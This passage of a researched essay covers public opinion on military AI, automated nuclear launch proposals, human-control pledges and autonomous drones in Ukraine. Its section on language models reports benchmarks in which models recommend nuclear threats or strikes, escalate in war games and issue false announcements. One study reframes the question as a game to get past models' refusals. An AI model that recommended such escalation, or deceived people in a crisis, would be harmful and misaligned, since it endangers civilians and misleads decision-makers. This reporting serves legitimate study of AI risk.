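Other participants spoke about errors more generally. One thought that designers "don't think every single option through", so things could go "horribly wrong". Another foresaw trouble if people left a machine "to make up its own mind". A third hoped that the AI "won't go rogue", and added that this was "the only thing really", which sounds more like a single reservation than dread. Hadlington and colleagues print this remark twice, under the need for human input and under the possibility of errors, so a reader could count one person as two. They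 take it to mean that AI might start to make its own decisions, but the speaker may equally have meant an ordinary malfunction.

Participants repeatedly raised accountability. One imagined an AI deciding to bomb a compound that "turned out" to be a school, and asked whether the programmer, the person overseeing the drone or "the people who were in the room" would be responsible. This is close to Sparrow's argument about the responsibility gap. Accountability made little difference to people's choices in the experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues, perhaps because people can raise it readily in conversation but give it little weight when shown figures on civilian deaths.

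Participants wanted humans to supervise the machines, but they also thought that humans caused the machines' faults. One said that a system "takes on the biases of whoever is creating it". These views are largely compatible, because the programmer who builds in a bias and the officer who notices a bad target are different people, and it makes sense to want the officer as a check on the programmer. Hadlington and colleagues nonetheless call the position somewhat paradoxical.

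### Where participants drew the line

Most participants were happy for AI to gather and analyse data and to take over dull tasks. They also welcomed machines that would keep soldiers out of danger, for instance by disposing of bombs or scouting a war zone. But they objected to a machine making the final decision. "My big no-no is when there's no human element," one said. Another wanted the AI to hand over to people "when it comes to execution and decision-making".

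Hadlington and colleagues say participants drew the line between non-lethal and lethal uses. But they also report that participants generally opposed letting AI make any final decision in defence, lethal or not, and wanted some human oversight even of the uses they accepted.

People make a similar distinction outside the armed forces. Hadlington and colleagues cite a 2020 study by the psychologists Schepman and Rodway, in which people were more comfortable with AI that detected fraud or looked for life on other planets than with AI that performed surgery or drove a car. Bigman and Gray had found that people were reluctant to let machines make decisions in both medicine and drone strikes. Some of the opposition to autonomous weapons probably comes from a general dislike of machines making serious decisions.

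It is less clear what participants would have thought of software that suggests targets for a person to approve. One of them thought the best arrangement was AI "accompanied with somebody who has an eye for these things", which would allow such software. But that participant evidently imagined somebody with the skill and time to disagree, not an officer who approves each target in a few seconds.

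Early warning is a harder case. Participants counted it among the acceptable uses because it protects everyone and kills nobody. One person in the group aged 31 to 40 supposed that Britain had a system to detect incoming nuclear missiles, and said that "if it's correct then great". The remark about starting a nuclear war by mistake comes from the same group and begins "If it's incorrect". The two fit together so well that they may be parts of a single comment, but Hadlington and colleagues identify only the group and print them separately, one as an example of an acceptable use and the other as an example of the fear of errors.

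If they are, the speaker was consistent in accepting a machine that gets it right while seeing what might follow if it got it wrong. Even if two people were speaking, one person could hold both views by letting the machine detect an attack and leaving the response to a human. American and Soviet commanders organised early warning roughly this way during the Cold War.

A leader with only minutes to respond has to rely almost entirely on information from the machines and their operators. So a use of AI that harms nobody directly could, through one false report, contribute to more deaths than any autonomous drone could cause. Hadlington and colleagues apply to their results a classification of military AI into support, non-kinetic and kinetic uses, which does not account for this danger. They put early warning in the two milder categories, where it belongs by function.

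Someone could reasonably accept automated warning if an alarm only sent up bombers, which commanders can recall, but reject it if an alarm could lead to a missile launch. Nobody asked the focus groups about that choice.

### Is the fear a misconception?

Hadlington and colleagues conclude that participants had many mistaken ideas about AI in defence, and that their assumptions generally came from inaccurate stories, conspiracy theories and misinformation on social media. Some of the participants' comments support this. One said, "We get our opinions from what we get in films." Another could not tell whether certain technologies were real or came from a television programme. Some followed developments on forums such as Reddit. One believed that public information was five to ten years out of date, and another believed that people would hear about new systems only through leaks.

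Hadlington and colleagues report that the best-known stories about AI, in which self-aware machines destroy, enslave or save humanity, "did not feature often" in the focus groups' discussions. They admit that this raises a question about how much influence the stories have. Participants in every group distrusted the news media, and several accused journalists of exaggerating or having an agenda.

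The two findings could both be true if people's beliefs about what exists came from a different source than their fears about what could happen. Films and rumours may have persuaded people that armed forces already had certain machines, without making them fear a fatal error or no human being involved. Hadlington and colleagues do not make this distinction in their conclusion or compare participants' beliefs with what armed forces had in service. Participants who assumed in 2022 that some weapons could already find and attack targets by themselves would have been correct, since the Harpy drone had done so for about three decades.

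The mistake Hadlington and colleagues explain most fully is the belief that AI only works within limits set by humans. "It is a system that humans have created," one participant said, and it performs the functions "that we tell it to". In response, their paper quotes a definition of AI from the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon. The definition covers systems that work in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight" and systems that learn from experience. This is a fair objection, because a system that learns can behave in ways nobody programmed.

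But this mistake should make people less afraid, because a machine that can only do as it is told cannot go rogue. To correct it, an official would have to explain that the system might do things its designers had not foreseen, so better information could increase the fear. Some participants may have been describing how AI ought to work, in which case the board's definition does not contradict them.

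People's comments about films are weak evidence too, because people often don't know where their opinions came from. Young and Carpenter's American experiment was a better test. In it, a reminder of killer-robot films had a significant effect only on heavy viewers of science fiction.

In any case, a fear can come from a film and still be justified. The false alarms of the Cold War are a better guide to that than the participants' viewing habits, and they support some of the fears much more than others:

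- **A machine reports an attack that is not happening.** This happened several times between 1979 and 1983 alone.
- **Nobody can stop a nuclear weapon "once it's set".** For a ballistic missile this is literally true after launch, whether a computer or a president made the decision.
- **A machine's error starts a nuclear war.** None of these errors led to a launch, but each time people with access to other evidence stood between the faulty computer and the weapons. The episodes are therefore poor evidence about a system without such people, which is what the focus group feared.
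- **A machine goes rogue.** If this means behaviour that nobody intended, the false alarms are examples of it. They offer no support for the idea of a machine with aims of its own.

The same history should also make people a little less confident in the human element, because humans corrected the machines' errors but also caused some of the false alarms. Those alarms are not relevant to the bombed school, for which the nearest precedent is the Patriot battery that shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

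The fear was therefore partly justified. Participants were vague about how the technology works and what armed forces already have, but they were right that warning systems make mistakes and that nobody can recall a missile, the two points that matter most for nuclear weapons.

### Who paid for the study

The British Ministry of Defence sponsored the research, and the ministry's ethics committee approved it. One of the six authors worked at the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Outside researchers cannot access the raw data because of the funder's restrictions. The authors declare no competing financial interests.

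The quotations are still genuine, but this may have affected what the researchers recommended. They want future policy to calm the public's main concerns as far as possible, and they warn that fears based on misconceptions could lead to excessive legislation that holds back British defence research. They also warn that people might trust AI too much, and they recommend open discussion as well as better information. Still, a ministry that wants to use AI has an interest in treating public worry as a communication problem. Clearer information is the wrong response to someone's fear of a weapon that nobody can stop if the weapon really has no abort command.

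The participants wanted to be consulted as well as informed. One suggested that the government hold an open conference. Another doubted there was much point in learning about military AI without a public consultation, since the armed forces would otherwise do as they liked. The participants accepted that some secrecy was necessary, because an enemy could read whatever the public could. But one distinguished military secrets from "the greater ethical argument", which voters could judge without knowing how any particular weapon worked.

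### A questionnaire about hopes and fears

The focus groups could not show how widespread these views were, but the same team had already begun work on a questionnaire that might. *The use of artificial intelligence in a military context* (Hadlington, Binder and colleagues, 2023) describes this work. On 5 and 6 April 2022, a month before the focus groups met, 1,590 members of online panels aged 18 to 75 filled in a first version. The researchers took its wording from earlier surveys, official documents on military AI and popular stories about the technology.

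They wrote 29 endings to the sentence "The use of AI in Defense could...", 14 of them hopeful and 15 worrying. The endings included "save lives" and "be used to spy on us". Participants rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers then divided the sample at random into two halves of about 795 people each. They used factor analysis on the first half, as Slovic and colleagues had for ratings of risk. They kept a statement only if it was closely tied to one factor and the factors together accounted for at least 40 percent of the variation in people's answers to it.

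Fifteen statements were left, nine about positive outcomes and six about negative ones. These two groups, or factors, account for about 43 percent of the variation in the answers, and they also fitted the second half of the sample acceptably. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer the statements within a group, with a maximum of 1. It was good for both groups, at 0.90 for the positive statements and 0.86 for the negative ones.

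But the statements closest to the focus group's worst fears did not survive:

| AI in defence could... | Reason for removal |
|---|---|
| "override essential human input in critical situations" | Too weakly tied to either factor |
| "lead to a catastrophic loss of human life" | Tied to both factors |
| "lead to the next armed conflict" | The factors accounted for too little of the answers |
| "threaten human existence" | None given |

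People may still have had these fears even though the statements were removed. A statement can fail such a test because it measures something separate from general pessimism about military AI, as the statements about losing control might. Of the six negative statements that remain, three are about misuse: unethical leaders, spying, and terrorists who turn the AI against society. The other three mention hacking, errors that cause collateral damage, and unforeseen consequences. A researcher using only this questionnaire would learn something about the fear of error but almost nothing about whether people think a human could stop the machine.

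On average, participants scored about 3.6 for positive outcomes and 3.7 for negative ones, so they leaned slightly towards agreeing with both. Scores differed little between men and women or between age groups. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.11, so people who expected many benefits were about as likely as anyone else to expect many harms.

Hadlington and colleagues offer two explanations. People may realistically expect a mixture of good and bad results, or they may have picked up all kinds of expectations from sources they never sorted or checked. The researchers lean towards the second because they think few people can know much about military AI. They write in one sentence both that their data cannot measure the influence of popular narratives and that these narratives clearly play a substantial role, but the survey does not support the second claim.

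A simpler explanation may be the wording. The statements are about what AI *could* do, so a well-informed person could agree that it could save lives and that it could kill the wrong people, without saying which is more likely or whether the benefits are worth the risk. Some people may also tend to agree with whatever they read. The researchers removed those who agreed with everything, but people with a milder tendency to agree would remain. This might explain why people with more negative attitudes to AI in general scored higher on both the harms and the benefits of military AI. The link with benefits was unexpected, and it was almost as strong as the link with harms.

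The questionnaire does not name particular weapons, so that it will not go out of date when the technology changes. As a result, it cannot show whether people feel differently about a supply computer and an autonomous drone. A nine-country survey in 2026 covered six specific uses of military AI, which is a better way to find out how much human control matters. Hadlington and colleagues called for further tests of their questionnaire, including translations and studies in other countries.

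### Estonia

In the British survey, people with a good opinion of AI in general tended to expect more benefits from it in defence. Eleri Lillemäe, Kairi Talves and Wolfgang Wagner found a similar pattern in their 2023 study of Estonia, a country known for its enthusiasm for digital technology. According to Hadlington and colleagues' summary of the study, Estonians with a good opinion of AI viewed its military uses more favourably and were less likely to see them as risky. Those who saw AI as a threat perceived more risk in its military uses and had more doubts about the systems' ability to make decisions.

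This link does not show which attitude came first, and a general trust in technology or in the state could produce both.

Estonians were enthusiastic about technology but still wanted to keep human control. *Lay representations of artificial intelligence and autonomous military machines* (Wagner, Viidalepp and colleagues, 2023) reports on six focus groups with 53 people, four held in Estonian and two in Russian. Participants watched a one-minute film in which an armed, tracked vehicle drives through a forest and meets an enemy vehicle. A person at a control panel fires the shot.

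Participants liked the idea of risking machines instead of soldiers, and some thought a machine would react faster and hesitate less. But they did not think anyone could fully trust a machine, because programmers make mistakes and hackers break in. Several wondered what would happen if a soldier raised his hands to surrender, since a machine might not understand the gesture, while a human would recognise it and perhaps feel pity. Some wanted international agreements like those on nuclear weapons.

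Pekarev (2024) points out in *Military AI and autonomous weapon systems* that the Estonian groups met in the spring of 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Pekarev, a major in the Estonian Defence Forces, was on the research team and wrote scenarios meant to make participants face the moral problems of killer robots, including who would be accountable. The British researchers asked broader questions, so a British participant's mention of the bombed school was better evidence of what comes to people's minds than similar comments in Estonia, where the moderators had raised the subject.

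The Estonian research was part of a European project to develop unmanned ground vehicles, so its sponsors, like the British ministry, had an interest in public acceptance. In Research in Estonia's *Most people yet to accept driverless military robots study shows* (2022), Wagner said most civilians would accept self-driving military vehicles only "if they were controlled by a human at all times". One of the researchers expected people to trust the vehicles more once they understood them.

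That may happen, but the link between general and military attitudes suggests that people may judge military AI partly by their experience of AI elsewhere. If so, they could become more comfortable with autonomous weapons because the AI in their phones and cars works well, even if the weapons are no easier to stop.

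## 2019 to 2026: AI and the decision to launch nuclear weapons

### A proposal for an American "dead hand"

The United States designed much of its nuclear command system during the Cold War, when it expected an attack to start deep inside the Soviet Union and leave its leaders time to respond. The deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that new Russian and Chinese weapons were shortening that time. Field (2019) reported in *Strangelove redux* that they meant hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and military AI. A president might no longer have time to learn of an attack, choose a response and send the order. Lowther and McGiffin suggested "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", and admitted that the idea "might seem unfathomable".

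The aim, as with the Soviet Perimeter system, was to convince an enemy that no strike could be fast enough to prevent retaliation. But a computer can't react to a stealthy missile that the radars miss. Automation could mostly save the time people spend checking a warning and deciding what to do. In 1979 and 1980, officers used that time to find out that the attacks on their screens were not real.

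A country can also deal with short warning by making sure it doesn't need to hurry. Missile submarines at sea are very hard to find, so a president who trusts them can wait until an attack has certainly happened. That works only if somebody with the authority to retaliate survives and can still reach the crews. This weakness is a reason to protect communications and the president's successors before considering handing the decision to a machine.

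The proposal found little support. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien 2019) replied within a month that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". Even Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who argued in 2021 that AI could make nuclear deterrence more stable, wrote that "we cannot outsource nuclear decision-making". Lowther and McGiffin (2024) repeated their case in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. They asked whether the existing system would let a president make a timely and accurate decision to retaliate, and answered, "We do not know." If so, nobody knows whether an automated replacement would be accurate either, and finding out would be even harder.

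### Warning, advice and launch

Besides launching weapons, AI could be used in nuclear command and control to help detect an attack, or to advise leaders on what an enemy intends and how to respond.

Optimists expect AI to help most with early warning. Schwartz and Horowitz review their arguments that AI can go through far more sensor data in a few minutes than people can, so it might raise fewer false alarms, miss fewer real attacks and give leaders longer to think. But engineers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train it on.

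Real attacks are also so rare that even a large improvement in warning systems would leave most alarms false. In the invented system from the account of Petrov's alarm, about 1 percent of alarms were real. If AI reduced false alarms from about one every 27 years to one every 270, that share would rise to only about 9 percent. An officer on duty would probably never have seen a false alarm and would have much less reason than Petrov to doubt one, so each false alarm could be more dangerous even though there would be fewer of them.

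Advice from AI carries a less visible risk, because a leader may keep full authority and still decide on the basis of distorted information. The Soviet Union had a computer program called VRYAN that estimated the risk of an American first strike but did not control any weapons. Its operators fed it mainly information that fitted what they already believed about American aggression. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the resulting bias contributed to the war scare of 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

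Bad advice can do more harm when decisions are rushed. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports a warning at a forum in New York that AI in defence systems could leave leaders less time to weigh their options and calm a crisis. This warning and the optimists' view could both be right, even though they seem to conflict. A country that detects an attack sooner gains time, but loses it again if its rival's computers also start to move forces within minutes.

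If a machine can launch nuclear weapons by itself, an error in the warning could cause a launch without anyone checking it first. An enemy could also try to hack the system to stop it from retaliating, or a third party could try to hack it to trigger a launch. Keeping the system off the internet would help but would not be enough, since American and Israeli software known as Stuxnet damaged an Iranian nuclear plant whose computers had no internet connection.

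### Experiments on automated nuclear threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether a government could gain anything by threatening to let a computer launch nuclear weapons. By Schelling's logic, such a threat should be more believable than one that a leader would have to carry out. Their participants were two samples of the British public and one of Members of Parliament.

The story is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine has ended, with Russia controlling much of the east, and Vladimir Putin is still in power. Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member. Putin warns NATO not to fire missiles or send strike aircraft at Russian forces there, and mentions that Russian radars and satellites could detect such an attack. He does not mention using nuclear weapons. Everyone read this version first and answered questions about it.

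Participants then read a second version, in which Putin says Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. Half also read that "Putin would make the final decision whether or not to use nuclear weapons". The other half read that the response would be "completely automated", that Russia's AI would launch if the warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft, and that "a computer—rather than Putin—would make the final decision". In the scenario, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order and, in the automated version, that the system is on.

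The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 participants. An open nuclear threat of either kind worked better than the vague warning. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 to 56 percent, and support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 percent. Automation then added to the effect:

- Participants put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher when a computer would decide than when Putin would.
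- Twenty percent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read that Putin would decide.
- They put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake, without NATO crossing the line at all, over 13 points higher.

Automation made no significant difference to how threatening Russia seemed, or to support for military spending or nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that an open nuclear threat, automated or not, had already pushed these answers close to their limits.

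The sentence about who makes the final decision was a strong hint, and a real system might well have an override. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore removed the sentence from both versions for their second experiment, with about 1,060 people in February 2024. Participants still thought that both nuclear use in general and accidental use were more likely with the automated system. They were no longer significantly more willing to give in to it, although the difference was in the same direction as before.

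In October 2024, 117 MPs took part in a third experiment with the milder wording. Because the sample was small, each MP read both threats in random order.

| MPs' answers | Vague warning | Putin decides | Automated launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |
| Unwillingness to cross the line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

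MPs did not find the automated threat significantly more believable or more prone to accidents. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when a computer would respond. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs either felt less sure of their estimates, because nobody can bargain with a computer, or thought an automated system would give them a better excuse for backing down. The experiment cannot show which explanation, if either, is right.

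Wording alone does not explain the gap between the public and MPs on accidents, since the second public sample read the same text as the MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz think that politicians may have more faith in the testing such a system would go through, though that would mean trusting Russian testing more than seems warranted. With 117 people, the study may also have been too small to detect a modest fear of accidents.

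These experiments are the most direct tests of the British focus group's fear of a machine that decides whether to use a nuclear weapon. They show that ordinary people expect more accidents when a computer controls the launch, even if they are not told that its decision is final. They do not show how much worse people find it if nobody can stop the computer. Readers were not told whether Putin could switch the system off after turning it on, and some may have assumed that he could. A fourth group, told that officers could cancel a launch order in the last minutes, would have helped to measure the difference.

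The system in the story also belongs to an enemy. Horowitz's earlier work on rivals and autonomous weapons suggests that a Briton who is frightened of a Russian launch computer might judge a British one differently. People can also think nuclear use is more likely without feeling more dread.

The fear of losing control is useful, however, to a government that wants to intimidate its neighbours. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that automation would raise the risk of nuclear use, and they do not recommend it, but their results give some reason to think that such a government might be tempted to automate.

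### Language models in nuclear crises

Other researchers have tested AI models rather than public opinion. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can write a strategic assessment in seconds, and armed forces have begun to use them for analysis. Researchers could test what a model would recommend without connecting it to a missile.

The largest test so far, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found that models rarely recommend using nuclear weapons but fairly often recommend threatening to use them. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios and put them to eight American and Chinese models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. In 76 of the scenarios, a nuclear-armed state faces a crisis and the model must recommend one of five actions: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear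 use. The researchers varied which state the model was advising and asked every question five times. The full test, which also covered arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, produced about 380,000 answers.

Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers to the crisis questions, and Claude never did. The models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of their answers, depending on the model. When the questions were repeated, all five runs agreed on only 43 percent of them, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. An officer who consulted such a model once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

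The models also recommended nuclear threats or strikes more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 percent). Some of this gap may reflect real differences in military doctrine, and Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias. Sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the share of such answers by 4 to 8 percentage points for three of the eight models.

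In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) got far more launches with a different set-up. Nine models each advised a fictional country, Alpha, on the last move of a ten-round board game against Beta. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and a launch would destroy Beta and win the game without risk of retaliation. Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and left civilians and ethics out of the instructions. Touchent presented the decision as a game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

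GPT-5.2 launched in every English-language run, even when Alpha was already certain to win. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 percent of runs when Alpha was losing and in none when it was level or ahead. Language made a large difference for some models. When victory was certain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs and in no Japanese ones. When Touchent kept the question in English, the model launched in 37 percent of runs if told to reason in Japanese and in 93 percent if told to reason in English.

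GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers to one set of questions and in 100 percent of its English answers to the other. The launch rate therefore depends as much on the game as on the model. Touchent made launching the winning move to see which models would still hold back, and the results do not show how likely an AI adviser would be to recommend a real attack.

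The third study of 2026, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of two rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, each over many turns. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides also announced what they intended to do, and these announcements could be false. Some games had a deadline.

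At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning weapons for limited strikes, in 95 percent of games. In 76 percent a side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. No model chose to give way or withdraw, and nuclear threats more often provoked the other side than made it back down. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against other models when there was no deadline, but with a deadline it escalated sharply and won three-quarters of its games. Testing it only without a deadline would have made it seem far more cautious than it was.

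All-out nuclear war happened three times in the simulation, always under a deadline. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, but a simulated accident turned its choice into all-out war. Payne had written a rule that occasionally replaced a player's move at random with a more aggressive one, to represent technical failures and misunderstandings. Only that player knew about the accident. In one of the two cases, GPT-5.2 had ordered strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Both cases are close to what the focus group imagined, a process that goes further than anyone intended and that nobody can call back. But Payne's rule caused the escalation, so these cases are not evidence of how often a real system would fail in that way.

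Earlier studies found similar tendencies in older models. Jensen and colleagues report that when Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run invented countries, most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, in rare cases to using nuclear weapons. Unlike the newer studies, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts. They gave both a crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive, though the game did not include nuclear weapons as an option.

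It is hard to say whether the nuclear results are alarming without a human comparison. People use nuclear weapons in games too. In war games that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, military officers, officials and academics could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command computers. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups that could exploit the weakness launched a nuclear attack. Simulated attacks kill nobody, and neither human players nor models have to answer to a cabinet, allies or voters.

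The results apply best to models used as advisers. They give good reason to distrust a single answer and to expect small changes in a question to change the advice. They are much weaker evidence about launch decisions, because all three 2026 studies used general-purpose models with short instructions, and a military system would have its own data, tools and tests. Payne writes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

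### Promises of human control

By late 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had said in some form that humans would keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea were the exceptions. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects the statements. The main ones differ in what they cover:

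| Date | Government | What should stay under human control |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | Nuclear weapons, under "human political control" at all times |
| August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | All actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Defence act for 2025 | US Congress | The carrying out of the president's decisions, through "positive human actions" |
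| February 2026 | India | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| 2026 | Russia | Nuclear weapons generally, with human judgement in "a decisive role" |
| May 2026 | United States | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |

The American, British and French promise of 2022 is the broadest of these, because it also covers the information a leader uses to decide. A warning system that sent its alarm to the president without an officer checking it first would probably break that promise, but it would not break the one Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in November 2024, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

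That agreement still mattered because it was a joint statement by two rivals. But New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls it "low-hanging fruit", on the grounds that leaders are very unlikely to give up the power to launch nuclear weapons anyway. That is probably true of most leaders most of the time, but a promise is most useful for the rare leader who would be tempted. A senior Soviet official did ask for a fully automated system in 1985, and British participants found an automated threat more believable.

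Both the Biden and Trump administrations have promised to keep a human in the loop in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. In 2022 the Biden administration promised this for "all actions critical to informing and executing" presidential decisions. The Trump administration's report of May 2026 promises it "in all cases", but omits the words "all actions critical to". Read strictly, the new wording requires a person somewhere in the process rather than at every critical step, though the change may be only editorial. Congress used softer language in the 2025 defence act, which says that AI "should not compromise" the principle of human action.

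Governments sent written replies to UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain. Pakistan supported human control over decisions on nuclear use and urged all nuclear-armed states to endorse it. Russia called human control of weapons with AI "an important constraint", but did not want international agreements to include terms such as "meaningful human control", because international law does not define them. Refusing the term makes it harder for governments to agree on a definition, as Article 36 argued in response to the same complaint.

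Governments without nuclear weapons have asked for more. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control, and warned against building AI into nuclear command. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

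### What the promises leave open

The nuclear-armed states have not agreed on what human control requires. The Arms Control Association reports that there are no common definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and that the major nuclear powers are not holding talks on how to put human control into practice. In *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*, the association calls a human in the loop necessary but "woefully insufficient".

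The phrase "human control over the decision" does not specify when the human must decide. In the story by Schwartz and Horowitz, Putin chooses to turn on the automatic launch system. He could say that he had already decided to use nuclear weapons if a certain condition was met, and had left a computer to detect when it was. Most people would not call that human control, but the phrase does not clearly rule it out. The 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France addresses this better because it also covers carrying out the decision.

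A promise to keep a human in the loop also may not specify how much the human must do. A president who only approves what a machine recommends is still in the loop, like the operator with ten seconds per target. The promise could require, for example, that at least one warning source reach the officers without passing through the AI. The chip failure of June 1980 did little harm largely because the officers had a separate source.

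Verification is harder still, because an automatic launch program may look like any other software, and a government could install it after inspectors leave. Missile silos are easier to verify because inspectors can count them in satellite images. A state could prove that it had no such program only by opening its nuclear command system to a rival, which would then learn how to attack the system. Even full access would not show whether an officer who approves launch orders really examines them.

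If the system includes a language model, a further problem is that no current method can verify that an advanced model will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, five identical runs often gave different answers, so an inspector who sees a model give one cautious answer learns little about what it will answer next time.

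A government that broke a promise of human control by automating its launch system to frighten an enemy would be easier to catch, because it would have to tell the enemy about the system. If it wanted only a backup, it could keep the system secret, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. The promise therefore has some force against automation used for blackmail, but much less against a secret backup.

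The American statement of May 2026 covers decisions to "terminate" nuclear use as well as to start it, but a president who orders an end to nuclear strikes can stop only the missiles that have not been launched. That would still be true if every government made the same promise and kept it.

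## 2022 to 2026: whether an autonomous weapon can be stopped after activation

A ballistic missile cannot be recalled partly because its designers gave it no way to receive an order to stop. In Ukraine, many small drones also cannot be recalled in the last part of their flight, because the enemy has jammed the radio link to the pilot and they continue without it.

### Jamming and drones that finish an attack alone

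After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both armies came to rely on cheap attack drones. A pilot watches video from the drone's camera and steers the drone into a vehicle, a trench or a person. The video and commands usually travel by radio, so both sides learned to jam the signal with radio noise. A low-flying drone can also lose contact when a hill or a row of houses comes between it and the pilot. The link therefore tends to fail near the target, where the drone flies lowest and the defenders have the most reason to jam it.

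Engineers found two ways around radio jamming. Some drones trail an optical fibre that carries the picture and the commands. Jamming does not affect the fibre, so the pilot can turn the drone away until the last moment, but the fibre adds weight, limits the range and sometimes snaps. Other drones carry software that recognises the target in the camera picture and keeps steering towards it after the radio link is lost. Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who raised the problem of the responsibility gap, describes such drones in the Jacobin interview *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026). An operator marks a person or a tank, and the drone chases that target when jamming makes it impossible to keep a human in the loop.

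By the time such a drone loses its link, the pilot has seen the target, chosen it and decided to strike it now, so the pilot loses only the chance to reconsider. But when a weapon searches for its own target, its sensors determine the exact object, time and place of the strike after the last human decision, as Article 36 explained in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024). The ICRC warns in its *Advocacy paper* for the 2026 UN talks that users of these weapons will probably not know who or what they hit.

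In August 2026 the New York Times reported that a fully autonomous Russian drone had killed three Ukrainian civilians that summer. According to Sparrow, somebody launched it in the general direction of a petrol station, and its software recognised the propane tanks and tried to crash into them. Sparrow doubted that the drone was fully autonomous, because people had chosen both the station and the kind of object to hit. He saw little new in its capabilities, but it used a widely available Nvidia chip, so others could build the same thing. His point about the definition is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether anyone could have stopped the drone. If the drone worked as the newspaper described, nobody was watching its approach and able to turn it away when people came into view.

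In the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), activists say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts, but armed forces have not yet introduced them widely.

### Which weapons an operator can call off

Armed forces have long used weapons that nobody can stop once activated, and some highly autonomous weapons have a working off switch.

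| Weapon | What a person decides beforehand | What can stop it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-tank mine | Where to lay it | A timer, in some models; otherwise somebody has to clear it |
| Homing missile | Usually the individual target | Usually nothing; some newer missiles can receive orders in flight |
| Loitering munition with a wave-off command | The search area, then the target on the screen | The operator, while the link works |
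| Ship defence gun | When to turn on the automatic mode | An override switch on board |
| Drone that guides itself at the end | The individual target | The pilot, until the link fails |

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then crashes into it. The Israeli Harpy finds and attacks its targets on its own. Its successor, the Harop, sends pictures to an operator who can call off the final dive.

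Mines are among the hardest of these weapons to stop, but Sparrow finds it hard to worry much about modern anti-tank mines. They can distinguish tractors from armoured vehicles, and some count passing vehicles so that a whole column is inside the minefield before the first explosion. They also stay where soldiers put them and react to very little. The American Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile is more autonomous. Sparrow says that its users fire it towards a group of enemy ships and it selects the most valuable one, or the next most valuable if an earlier missile has already destroyed that ship.

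An abort command is more useful when a weapon can select from a wider range of targets and does so for longer. A missile that locks on to one warship in open sea has few chances to hit the wrong target, but a mine that is still active five years after the war has many, even if its sensor is good, because tractors and buses now use the road.

### Eighteen seconds

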